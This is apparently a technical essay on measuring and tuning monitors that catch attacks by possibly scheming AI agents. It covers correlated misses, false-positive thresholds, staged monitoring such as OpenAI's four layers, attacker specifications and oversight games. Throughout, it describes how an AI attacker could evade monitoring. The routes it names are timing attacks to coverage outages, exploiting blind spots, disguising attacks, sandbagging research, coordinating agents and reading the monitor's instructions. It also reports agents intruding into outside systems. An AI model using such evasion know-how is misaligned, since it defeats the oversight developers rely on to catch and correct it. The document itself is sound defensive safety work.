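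According to Help Net Security, OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for how it monitors each type of workload, and to have its systems shut down workloads that fall short. If that works, an unmonitored run will stop instead of continuing. Functional safety engineers prefer devices that fail this way, such as a valve that closes when it loses power.

The formula requires the share of attacks that reach a monitor, so even an accurate coverage figure may be the wrong input if it measures the share of runs monitored. The share of runs is a good substitute only if attacks are spread evenly across runs. If 99.9% of runs are monitored but the attacker places half its attacks in the remaining 0.1%, only half of the attacks reach a monitor.

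### Attacks in several steps and repeated attacks

Some attacks take several steps, and the company can stop them by catching any one step. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the monitor scores each step separately and flags 50% of harmful steps. If its misses are independent, it misses all five steps with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so it catches the attack about 97% of the time. If it instead flags either every step or none, it catches the attack only 50% of the time, the same as if the attack had one step.

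Real monitors will fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little correlation between misses greatly increases the share of attacks missed. If one attack in five is all-or-nothing and the misses in the other four are independent, the monitor catches 87.5% of attacks. The 12.5% it misses is four times what the independent calculation predicts.

There are good reasons to expect overlap. The same model evaluates every step with the same instructions and threshold. If it misses one step of an attack because the system is unfamiliar, it will probably miss the next one too. The steps also share a purpose and often a cover story, so a story that gets one step past the monitor may work for the others. An attacker that gets one step through has good reason to continue in the same way. If the run never reaches the monitor, all five steps are missed.

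Engineers know this problem from hardware. If two identical valves each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in 10,000. But if a tenth of each valve's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both will fail on roughly one demand in 900. An annex in Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010) explains how to calculate the effect of these common cause failures. It covers only hardware, so a developer can use the idea but has no ready-made figure for how often a model's misses coincide.

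Two monitors with 90% recall each would together catch 99% of attacks if their misses were independent, but models trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same attacks. To measure their combined recall, the developer has to run both on the same staged attacks and count how many both miss.

Some attacks are hard to see in any single step. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm, and coordination that only becomes visible across several agents. A monitor that reads the whole run can sometimes do better than the step-by-step calculation suggests, so the developer should measure recall on complete runs instead of calculating it from single steps. If an attack is spread over several runs, the monitor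 needs to see the related runs together.

Repeated attempts help an attacker who needs only one success. If the company intercepts 90% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attacks gets through is 65%. If the failures fully coincide, there is a 10% chance that all ten get through and a 90% chance that none do. On average, one attack gets through in both cases, so the company can't tell from its interception rate alone which of these risks it faces.

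### When the demand is an attacker

Pressure builds up in a tank whether or not the relief valve is working, but an attacker may wait until the monitor is down, choose the kind of work with the lowest coverage, or try only the attacks it expects the monitor to miss. This undermines the formula h / d, because the number of attacks a year depends partly on the monitor. A better monitor might deter the model from attacking, or it might lead the model to wait for a better opportunity. A year without attacks is consistent with either, and also with a model that isn't scheming.

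The probability of failure also means something different for hardware, where engineers calculate it mainly from random breakdowns. If a valve breaks unnoticed λ times a year on average, and engineers test it every T years, it is broken for about λT/2 of its life. A valve that breaks once in 50 years and is tested yearly has a PFD of about 0.01, and testing it twice as often would halve that.

Recall doesn't work like this, because a model doesn't wear out. If it misses an attack today, it will probably miss the same attack tomorrow. A blind spot is more like a design error, which IEC 61508 handles mostly through rules on how engineers develop and check a device. Testing the monitor more often gives a more precise estimate of recall but doesn't raise it. Recall also depends on which attacks it is measured on.

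Coverage behaves partly like the valve. If a connection that feeds logs to the monitor breaks once a year and nobody notices for a week, the company loses about 2% of its coverage, enough to account for the 0.98 in the example. Daily checks would cut the loss to less than 0.3%. These figures apply only to attacks that happen at random times, because an attacker that notices the outage can time its attack to fall within it.

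The company can avoid guessing how often the model will attack by requiring that, if the monitored model attempts an attack of the specified kind, the company will intercept it with a probability of at least 90%. The last factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula is conditional in the same way, because it is the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the model schemes.

One might object that a conditional claim doesn't tell anyone how safe the system is. *Safety Cases* holds that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, and "if the model attacks, we will probably stop it" leaves out how likely an attack is. But the claim does bound the harm. The probability that an attack happens and succeeds is

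P(attempt) × P(not intercepted, given an attempt),

and P(attempt) can't be more than 1. If the company intercepts at least 90% of attempts, a single opportunity to attack leads to a successful attack at most 10% of the time, even if the model is certain to try. Good evidence that the model attacks in at most 1% of such situations would reduce the bound to 0.1%, but the 10% holds without it.

The bound applies to each attempt, and the model decides how many attempts to make. The company can limit that number by withdrawing the model once an attack is intercepted. If the company intercepts a share I of attacks and its failures are independent, an average of (1 − I) / I attacks succeed before the first interception. That is about 0.11 at 90% interception and 0.25 at 80%, however long the model would have kept trying. This is far better than seven unstopped attacks a year, and the company can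 achieve it without improving the monitor.

The rule gives no protection against an attacker that has found a reliable blind spot, because the monitor never catches a first attempt. It also doesn't make a 10% chance of failure acceptable when one successful attack would be catastrophic. For such harms, the company needs safeguards that don't depend on the monitor, such as denying the model the access it would need, and it should count them as reducing the risk only if they would still work when the monitor fails.

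## Setting the threshold under a false-positive limit and an audit budget

Once a developer knows what recall it needs, it has to find a threshold that delivers that recall without flagging more runs than its reviewers can read. A recall figure means little without its false-positive rate, and published figures often come with a rate far too high for a company's reviewers to handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 agent transcripts, some harmful and some not, and reported recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. At the invented company, a 10% rate would produce 20,000 flags a day for reviewers who can read 200. The paper capped the rate because a common alternative, the F1 score, combines recall with precision and so depends on the share of harmful runs in the test set, which is far higher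 than in real traffic.

### Extrapolating from 5% to 0.1%

Suppose a monitor has 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Its recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on how its scores are distributed. Assume that scores for harmless runs and attacks both follow logistic distributions (bell curves with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve) of equal spread, with attacks centred higher. The odds of flagging an attack are then a fixed multiple of the odds of flagging a harmless run, whatever the threshold. At the 5% false-positive rate, the odds are 19 to 1 for an attack and 1 to 19 for a harmless run, so the multiple is 361. At 0.1%, the odds of flagging a harmless run are 1 to 999, so the odds of flagging an attack are 361 to 999, a recall of about 27%.

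The same monitor has an AUROC of about 0.986, which looks excellent because the AUROC barely reflects the far left edge of the curve.

The literature on diagnostic tests uses a more general version of this relationship:

logit(recall) = a + b · logit(false-positive rate),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope b is the spread of the harmless scores divided by the spread of the attack scores, and a is the distance between the centres of the two distributions divided by the spread of the attack scores. Equal spreads give b = 1, and a is then ln 361, or about 5.9. The table shows how much the slope matters for monitors that all have 95% recall at 5%:

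| False-positive rate | Recall if b = 0.7 | Recall if b = 1 | Recall if b = 1.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 19% | 3% | 0.5% |

The company could estimate b by also measuring recall at 1%, but the estimate would be poor. If the monitor flags 78 of 100 staged attacks at that rate, its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 86%. Extending the line to 0.1% gives a recall of 11% from the lower value and 56% from the higher one, even if the 95% recall at 5% is exactly right.

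The formula also assumes a particular shape for the far tail of the scores, where there are few data to check it. If the scores instead follow normal distributions of equal spread, with the same recall at a 5% false-positive rate, recall at 0.1% is 58%, twice the logistic figure. Real traffic may follow neither curve. For example, if 0.2% of harmless runs are authorised security tests that score exactly like attacks, recall at a 0.1% limit cannot exceed 50%, and results at 5% would not show this. The formula can help a company decide whether to test a monitor further, but the company must measure recall at 0.1% to verify a requirement set at that limit.

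### Three ways to state the limit

A company can limit the false-positive rate, the number of reviews a day or the precision. The invented company's own monitor has 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which currently produces about 200 reviews a day and a precision of 0.09%, so limits set at these three values all give the same threshold. When conditions change, the same limits give different thresholds. The recalls below assume logistic scores with b = 1.

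| Change | False-positive rate at most 0.1% | At most 200 reviews a day | Precision at least 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic doubles, with the same mix of work | 400 reviews a day, 90% recall | 200 reviews a day, 82% recall | 400 reviews a day, 90% recall |
| Harmless runs become twice as likely to pass the old threshold | Recall falls to 82% | Recall falls to 82% | Recall falls to 80% |
| Attacks become five times rarer | No change | No change | Recall falls to 50% |

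The precision target works worst. When attacks become rarer, the company has to raise the threshold and catch a smaller share of them, even though the monitor and the harmless work haven't changed. If attacks became ten times rarer, no threshold would meet the target. The company also can't check a precision target before deployment, because nobody knows how often the monitored model attacks.

A limit on daily reviews matches the scarce resource, which is reviewers' time. But if the company sends reviewers the 200 highest-scoring runs each day, it has to wait until the day ends, which is too late for attacks that need a response within the hour. Whether an attack gets flagged also depends on the other runs that day.

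A false-positive rate avoids both problems, though the workload then grows with traffic. I would write the requirement as a recall at a stated false-positive rate, and derive that rate from the audit budget and the highest traffic the company expects. If the invented company expects 300,000 runs a day by the end of the year, the rate should be 200 in 300,000, or 0.067%. The company also has to keep checking the rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models in live use, and the same changes can push the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold over the limit.

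### Choosing the threshold from harmless runs

If the threshold is set so that 0.1% of a sample of 10,000 harmless runs score above it, the false-positive rate in live use has about a 58% chance of exceeding the 0.1% limit. Only ten runs in the sample score above that threshold, and the highest scores in a sample vary a lot by chance.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a method that controls this chance. In Neyman-Pearson classification, a developer keeps one type of error below a fixed limit and then makes the other as rare as possible. For a monitor, the error to limit is the false alarm. The procedure is:

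1. Finish building the monitor, then collect n harmless runs that played no part in building it.
2. Score these runs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the false-positive limit α (here 0.1%) and the acceptable chance δ that the true rate exceeds it (here 5%).
4. For each position k in the sorted list, calculate v(k), an upper bound on the chance that a threshold at the k-th score breaks the limit.
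5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every run that scores above the k-th score.

The formula for the fourth step is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. To see where it comes from, imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly 0.1% of all harmless runs exceed. The k-th score is below this ideal only if at least k of the n sampled runs are below it, and each run is below it with probability 1 − α. The sum is the probability of that happening. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, which is a great advantage over the logit formula.

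The strictest threshold the sample offers is its highest score, which breaks the limit with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. That has to be at most δ, so the company needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 harmless runs, the figure that Tong and colleagues give. For a 0.1% limit, it takes at least 2,995. Ben-Levi and colleagues used 620 harmless runs, which was ample for their 5% limit but could not support a limit below about 0.48% at the same confidence.

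And 2,995 is the best case. The company has to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample, and the resulting false-positive rate averages only 0.033%, so most of the audit budget goes unused. More harmless runs let the company lower the threshold safely. The last column again uses the company's own monitor and logistic scores with b = 1:

| Harmless runs | Runs allowed above the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
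|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 88% |

Harmless runs are easy to collect, since the company completes 3,000 of them in about 20 minutes. But the formula treats the runs as independent, and 3,000 consecutive runs may come from a handful of projects, so a random sample over several weeks would be better. The sample might also contain a real attack, which could raise the threshold to that attack's score. Reviewers should therefore read the highest-scoring runs before the company sets the threshold. They should remove real attacks but keep harmless runs that look alarming, because those are the runs that cause false alarms.

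The company can then measure recall on staged attacks at the chosen threshold. If it doesn't like the result and rewrites the monitor's instructions, it has to repeat the procedure with fresh harmless runs.

### Controlling the average instead

Conformal risk control is a related statistical method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-positive rate below the limit on average, over all the samples the company might have drawn. The company picks the lowest threshold at which

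(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 10,000 harmless runs, this method allows nine above the threshold instead of four, so the monitor uses nearly the whole audit budget and catches more attacks. The method needs only 999 runs for a 0.1% limit, but even with 10,000 there is about a 46% chance that the chosen threshold's false-positive rate exceeds 0.1%. A company that resets its threshold every week and only wants to plan its reviewers' workload may accept that risk. If it has to assure someone that this particular monitor meets the limit, it needs the Neyman-Pearson method.

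Conformal risk control is more flexible because it can limit any bounded loss that doesn't increase as the threshold rises. Suppose the company has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day. They have 2,400 minutes in total, or 0.012 minutes for each of the 200,000 runs, and the company can set the threshold to keep the average review time per run within that limit. The longest possible review time then replaces the 1 in the formula. If a review can take up to 60 minutes, the company needs at least 4,999 harmless runs.

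Both guarantees require future harmless runs to resemble the sample. Neither says anything about recall against an attacker that chooses its attacks.

### Tied scores and the saturation floor

The calculations so far assume that the company can set the threshold anywhere. But language models often score in whole numbers, which gives many runs the same score. For example, the monitors in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues score suspicion from 1 to 10.

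Suppose 0.4% of harmless runs at the invented company get the highest score, 10. If the monitor flags only runs that score 10, it flags 800 harmless runs a day. The only threshold with a lower false-positive rate is one that flags nothing. The share of harmless runs that get the highest score is the monitor's saturation floor. If the false-positive limit is below that floor, no threshold that flags any runs can meet it, however well the monitor ranks the remaining runs.

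The company could send reviewers a random 200 of the 800 flagged runs, but that would cut recall to a quarter of its previous value. If 88% of attacks score 10, reviewers would see only 22% of attacks. Making the score finer is usually better. Pramod and colleagues average several answers from the monitor, and with five answers there are 46 possible averages instead of ten scores. This helps only with runs where the monitor's answers vary. A harmless run that gets a 10 every time still ties with the attacks, and separating the two requires different instructions, more information or another model.

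Ties also make it important whether the monitor flags runs that score exactly at the threshold. The method in Tong and colleagues flags only runs that score strictly above it. If the threshold, which is the k-th score in the sample, is 10, no run can score higher, so the monitor respects the false-positive limit but is useless because it flags nothing. An engineer who changes "above" to "at or above" to get the flags back loses the guarantee that the limit holds.

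### Counting per action or per run

A monitor that scores each action separately can have a low false-positive rate per action but a high one per run. If each run has 50 actions and false alarms are independent, a monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless actions will flag 4.9% of harmless runs, or about 9,800 a day. To flag only 0.1% of harmless runs, it would have to flag only 0.002% of harmless actions. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, so the true per-run rate will be lower than 4.9%, but the company has to measure it.

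Longer runs are more likely to be falsely flagged. Under the same assumptions, the monitor flags 63% of harmless runs with 1,000 actions. A few very long runs could therefore force the company to raise the threshold for all runs, and the monitor could then miss attacks in short runs that it would have caught at the lower threshold. Separate thresholds for short and long runs would fix this, but the company would then need a sample of at least 2,995 harmless runs for each group.

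The right unit for counting false positives depends on what a flag triggers. If the monitor blocks single actions, every false block affects users, and the company should limit those too. If a flag sends the run to a reviewer, the reviewer reads the run once, however many actions the monitor flagged. Pramod and colleagues count this way, treating a harmless transcript with one or more flags as one false positive.

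Counting per run can overstate a monitor's performance, though, because it credits flags raised after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore also use a stricter measure, which credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the harmful goal. Their best monitors had an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that a user splits into innocent-looking requests, but every monitor they tested did poorly at raising its first flag in that window. A company that adopts this measure should not also count late flags under the timely-response factor in the interception formula, because that would penalize the monitor twice for the same failures.

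### Monitoring in stages

Few companies can afford to have a strong model study every run closely, so they stack cheap and expensive monitors in stages. The invented company could arrange its monitor like this:

| Stage | Harmless runs entering each day | Harmless runs passed on | Attacks passed on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap screening | 200,000 | 5% | 98% |
| Model review | 10,000 | 10% | 95% |
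| Investigation | 1,000 | 20% | 95% |
| Human review | 200 | | |

The false-positive rates multiply to 0.1%, which fits the audit budget. Recall also multiplies, so it falls to 88% (98% × 95% × 95%). In return, the company saves computing. If screening takes one unit of compute per run, review takes 100 and investigation takes 2,000, the chain uses 3.2 million units a day, compared with 400 million for investigating every run.

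Each percentage in the last column is a share of the attacks that reach that stage, so multiplying recalls measured separately can give the wrong answer. Two stages that each catch 95% of attacks catch about 90% together if their misses are independent, but 95% if they miss the same attacks. Missing the same attacks does less harm here than it does with two monitors that can each raise a flag alone, because here an attack escapes if either stage misses it. The company should run test attacks through the whole chain and count how many are still flagged at the end.

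A later stage cannot recover an attack that an earlier one dropped, so early thresholds have to be loose. Random sampling at an early stage misses especially many attacks. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that this traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into outside systems. At that sampling rate, even perfect later stages would catch only about one attack in 500.

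### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has described one of the most detailed staged systems. In August 2026, OpenAI said that classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and escalate possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers, numbered from 0 to 3, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the details:

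- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, the small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
- In layer 1, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- In layer 2, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read transcripts from earlier in the agent's work and run code in an isolated environment. One type of investigator looks for security incidents, another for behaviour that deserves research.
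- In layer 3, which covers sensitive workloads, an investigator compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence and decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The sample adds little recall. If the probes catch 98% of attacks, the sample raises recall to 98.1%, and if they miss a new kind of attack entirely, it raises recall on those attacks from zero to 5%. The sample is more useful for finding what the probes miss, provided the behaviour is common enough. At the invented company, with one attack every five days, a 5% sample would find, about once every 14 years, an attack that the screening had missed.

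OpenAI sends training runs of its most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to layer 1 without using the probes. This takes more computing, but it means the probes can't wrongly filter out an attack before it reaches layer 1. For these workloads, the layer 1 model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

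The final step, getting an alert to a person, is less complete. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. But Diario TI notes that outside frontier training these alerts go out only during working hours, and that they are off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so an attack at a random time would usually wait until staff return. For Codex traffic, even high recall in the first layers doesn't lead to a prompt human response.

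OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an average of about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, though this varies substantially between workloads. If a company monitored half of its computing, its total computing bill would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Searching for incidents afterwards is also expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old data to establish how far its agents intruded into government and other websites.

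*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes papers from two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with similar designs. Both systems start with probes that need little compute and escalate to a language model. Both target misuse by people, and neither paper addresses whether a model could learn during training to evade the probes. This omission matters a great deal for a scheming model, because the first-stage probes limit the recall of every later stage.

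### Reviewers as the last stage

Setting the threshold to keep reviewers fully occupied ignores its effect on their accuracy. The invented company's five reviewers have 12 minutes for each of their 200 daily flags, and would have only six if the company doubled the number of flags.

With logistic scores and b = 1, doubling the false-positive rate raises the monitor's recall from 90% to about 95%. If reviewers uphold 95% of correct flags at their current pace, the company now confirms 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, of the attacks that reach the monitor. If the extra work makes reviewers hurry and they uphold only 85% of correct flags, the company confirms just under 81% of attacks, which is fewer than before. Doubling the false-positive rate is worthwhile only if reviewers still uphold more than about 90% of correct flags.

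These reviewer figures are invented, and the effect of workload on accuracy will differ between teams. The company can measure it by giving reviewers a mix of correct flags from staged attacks and ordinary false alarms at several daily workloads. It may find that the best threshold sends reviewers fewer runs than they have time to read.

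## Specifying the attacker, including a stronger model that disguises its attacks

The invented company's monitor flags 90% of attacks within the audit budget, but that figure describes only the attacks that somebody staged to measure it. Suppose the company's testers staged 1,000 attacks of four kinds:

| Kind of attack | Staged | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting company data | 400 | 396 | 99% |
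| Copying restricted files to an outside server | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Switching off a safeguard | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | 100 | 39 | 39% |
| All kinds | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers happened to stage. With 800 deletions instead of 400, and the same recall for each kind, the overall figure would be 92.6%, although the monitor would be no better. The average would still be useful if attacks arrived in fixed proportions, as equipment faults roughly do, but the monitored model chooses its attacks. If it chooses to do safety research badly, the company's recall is 39%.

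### Average and worst-case recall

If R(s) is the monitor's recall against strategy s at the working threshold, and w(s) is the share of staged attacks that use that strategy, then

average recall = Σ w(s) · R(s)

worst-case recall = min R(s), over all strategies s that the attacker specification permits.

The difference affects how many attacks succeed. In the earlier example, coverage, review and response multiplied to 0.903, so the company intercepts 81% of attacks on average but only 35% of the worst kind. If it withdraws the model after the first interception, and its failures to intercept are independent, an average of 0.23 attacks succeed before that point at the 81% rate and 1.8 at the 35% rate.

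Detection rates can vary this widely in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which monitors caught every attack of one conspicuous kind but almost none of the deliberate underperformance on a set of exam questions. The two tests used different monitors.

The company should work out the minimum separately for each harm. A monitor's weakness at catching bad research doesn't help a model destroy data, and the two harms may also require different levels of recall. A recall of 39% might be tolerable for bad research that colleagues would later catch, while 99% might be too low for deleting the only copy of some data.

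The minimum detection rate over every imaginable attack strategy would be useless, because some attack will always look exactly like legitimate work to the monitor. The monitor flags that attack no more often than it flags harmless runs, which is 0.1% of the time. The worst-case detection rate is therefore useful only once the company has written down what the attacker can and cannot do.

The minimum is also harder to estimate than the average. Suppose the company tests 20 strategies with 20 attacks each, and the true recall is 90% against all of them. By chance alone, the lowest measured recall will be 75% or less about 59% of the time, so the company should retest the strategies with the lowest measured recall using fresh attacks. Overestimating the minimum is more dangerous. The measured minimum leaves out any strategy that no tester thought of, so it can be far too high.

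### The design basis threat

Nuclear security has the same problem, since no fence or guard force can stop every conceivable attacker. The field therefore uses a design basis threat, a written description of the adversary that a site's protection must be able to defeat. The standard guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), includes a template with blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, tools, planning skills, computer skills and persistence, and whether an insider helps them.

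The form contains no list of attacks. Each plant operator works with the regulator to derive attack scenarios from all credible combinations of the attributes. An attacker specification for a monitor should likewise permit any strategy that an attacker with the stated attributes could carry out. Then, if a tester finds a new strategy that gets past the monitor, the developer can't dismiss it for not being on a list.

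Some of the guide's rules for filling in the form apply to monitors almost unchanged. For example, an adversary's attributes should be a combination that could realistically occur together, not the most extreme value of each. This rules out an attacker that knows every detail of the monitor's setup but has no access to any system where it could have learned them.

Authorities should also ignore existing defences when they judge what an adversary can do, because an operator might later remove a defence that the written threat doesn't seem to require. Likewise, a developer shouldn't leave out a kind of attack just because the current monitor catches it easily, since the next monitor might miss it.

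The rule on motive matters most for AI. The IAEA advises caution about excluding a highly capable adversary solely because it seems to lack a motive. Even if a developer has run many propensity evaluations and found no sign of scheming, the specification should assume that the model is trying as hard as it can to evade the monitor. The monitor is there in case those evaluations are wrong.

The guide treats the design basis threat as sensitive information. A developer has an extra reason to protect its attacker specification, because the monitored model could learn from it which attacks the monitor doesn't have to catch. The developer should keep the specification out of the model's training data and out of any files the model's agents can read.

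In the nuclear system, the state is mainly responsible for adversaries too capable for the operator to handle. An AI developer usually has no one else to take responsibility for such attackers. If the developer leaves an attacker out of the specification, it should record why and name the other safeguard against that attacker, such as withholding the access the attack would need.

Developers have an advantage over nuclear authorities, who have to infer an adversary's skills from intelligence reports and past incidents. A developer can run the monitored model as the attacker and observe what it does, although a scheming model might deliberately underperform.

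### Fields for an AI attacker

The invented company could fill in its own form like this:

| Field | What it fixes | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability relative to the monitor | Which model attacks, and how far it outperforms the monitor on the relevant work | The company's best coding agent, one generation newer than the monitor |
| Knowledge of the monitor | What the attacker knows about the monitor's existence, instructions, threshold and past misses | Knows the instructions but not the threshold |
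| Feedback | Whether the attacker learns about flags | Notices blocked actions but not silent flags |
| Attempts | How many attacks it can make before the company withdraws it | One per agent |
| Coordination | How many agents act together, and how they communicate | Up to 20 agents that share a code repository |
| Tools and permissions | Which systems the attacker can reach | Those of an ordinary coding run |

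The capability entry should name a model, because "highly capable" will mean something different in a year. It should also compare that model with the monitor on the kind of work being monitored, since an attacker may be far ahead of its monitor in programming but level with it in biology.

The attacker's knowledge of the monitor determines whether average or worst-case recall is the better prediction. An attacker that knows nothing about the monitor and picks one of the four kinds of attack at random faces a recall of about 81%, the average of the four figures. If it knows where the monitor is weak, it faces 39%. Coding agents often work inside the company's repositories, where they might come across the monitor's instructions, so the company should assume they know the instructions unless it can show they can't access them.

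An attacker can partly make up for missing knowledge by making more attempts. If it tries each of the four kinds once, without knowing which is weakest, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one past the monitor if the outcomes are independent. OpenAI uses a measure of this type when it tests whether its models resist attempts to talk them into giving harmful help. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The same measure would suit a monitor, with n taken from the specification.

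The company partly controls how much feedback an attacker gets and how many attempts it can make, so these entries in the specification are commitments as well as assumptions. "One attempt per agent" is true only if the company withdraws an agent after its first confirmed attack. Coordination between agents can defeat this limit. If 20 agents all use the worst attack before anyone has reviewed the first flag, about 13 of the attacks succeed at a 35% interception rate. Training can also defeat it, because a model whose reward depends on the monitor's verdicts gets feedback on an enormous number of attempts.

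### Why disguise works better for a stronger model

The monitor can flag a disguised attack only if it understands the work well enough to identify a part that serves no legitimate purpose. A trainee accountant auditing complicated trades has the same difficulty. If he can't follow the honest trades, he can't pick out the fraudulent one, so he queries nearly everything, which a monitor's audit budget wouldn't allow, or nearly nothing.

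The logistic model from the discussion of thresholds, with factors invented for illustration, shows how quickly disguise can lower recall. At 90% recall, the odds that the monitor flags an attack are 9 to 1. If disguise cuts those odds tenfold, recall falls to 47%, and if it cuts them a hundredfold, recall falls to 8%. A stronger model's harmless work may also look stranger to the monitor. If that doubles the odds of a false alarm, the company has to raise the threshold to stay within its false alarm limit, and recall in the tenfold case falls further, from 47% to 31%.

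How much the monitor needs to understand depends on the harm. OpenAI concludes from its evaluations that a monitor can recognize many highly destructive actions even if it sees only what the model did. Deliberately poor work is much harder to identify because it looks like an honest mistake or a lack of ability. As the capability gap widens, a developer can therefore expect recall to fall most for attacks where the evidence lies in the quality of the work.

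### What oversight games show about the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure this effect. They had 14 language models from early 2025 or before play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, with models of different strengths playing each other in both roles. They measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

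From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Elo ratings come from chess, and they turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)),

where O is the overseer's rating in the game and A is the adversary's. An adversary 400 points ahead wins ten times for every loss. They then fitted lines that relate skill in each role to general capability, allowing for a level below which a model can't play at all and another above which more capability doesn't help.

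| Game | The overseer's task | As models get stronger | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Adversaries improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
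| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, adversaries don't | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, using the number of steps that works best for each game. A single overseer facing the whole gap can't do better on the same fitted lines. The figures are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart.

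Backdoor Code is the closest to a monitor's job. The adversary received one of 225 competition programming problems with a correct solution and had to alter the program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. The overseer read the code five times and decided by majority vote. Engels and colleagues found that stronger adversaries won more often because they produced working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker models.

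A win rate in this game is therefore a poor guide to recall:

P(adversary wins) = P(the attack works) × (1 − recall on working attacks).

If a weak adversary's attacks work 30% of the time and a strong one's work 80% of the time, and the overseer catches 60% of working attacks from either, the adversaries win 12% and 32% of their games. Oversight seems much worse against the strong adversary, even though recall is 60% in both cases. The rules also don't penalize false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game.

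So the 10.0% isn't a forecast of a monitor's recall, and the experiment neither directly supports nor refutes the idea that stronger models hide their attacks better. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the backdoors sat in single short programs, and many of them would have been obvious to a person. But the effect of a capability gap differed greatly between tasks, and this lesson does apply to monitors. A developer can't measure the effect on one kind of attack and apply the result to another. In Backdoor Code, stronger overseers were hardly better than weak ones, which suggests that a more capable monitor won't always make up for the recall lost to a more capable attacker.

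### Monitorability when reasoning is visible

Monitoring is easier when the monitor can read the reasoning that the monitored model writes out before it acts. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can determine what the model is really doing from the information available to it. Monitorability belongs in the attacker specification because a monitor can lose recall when a new model reveals less, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

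OpenAI measures it with a suite of evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. The model under test performs a task, a second model answers a question about what it did, and the evaluators compare the answer with the known truth. OpenAI describes three kinds of question:

- In intervention tests, the evaluators change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
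- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict some checkable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

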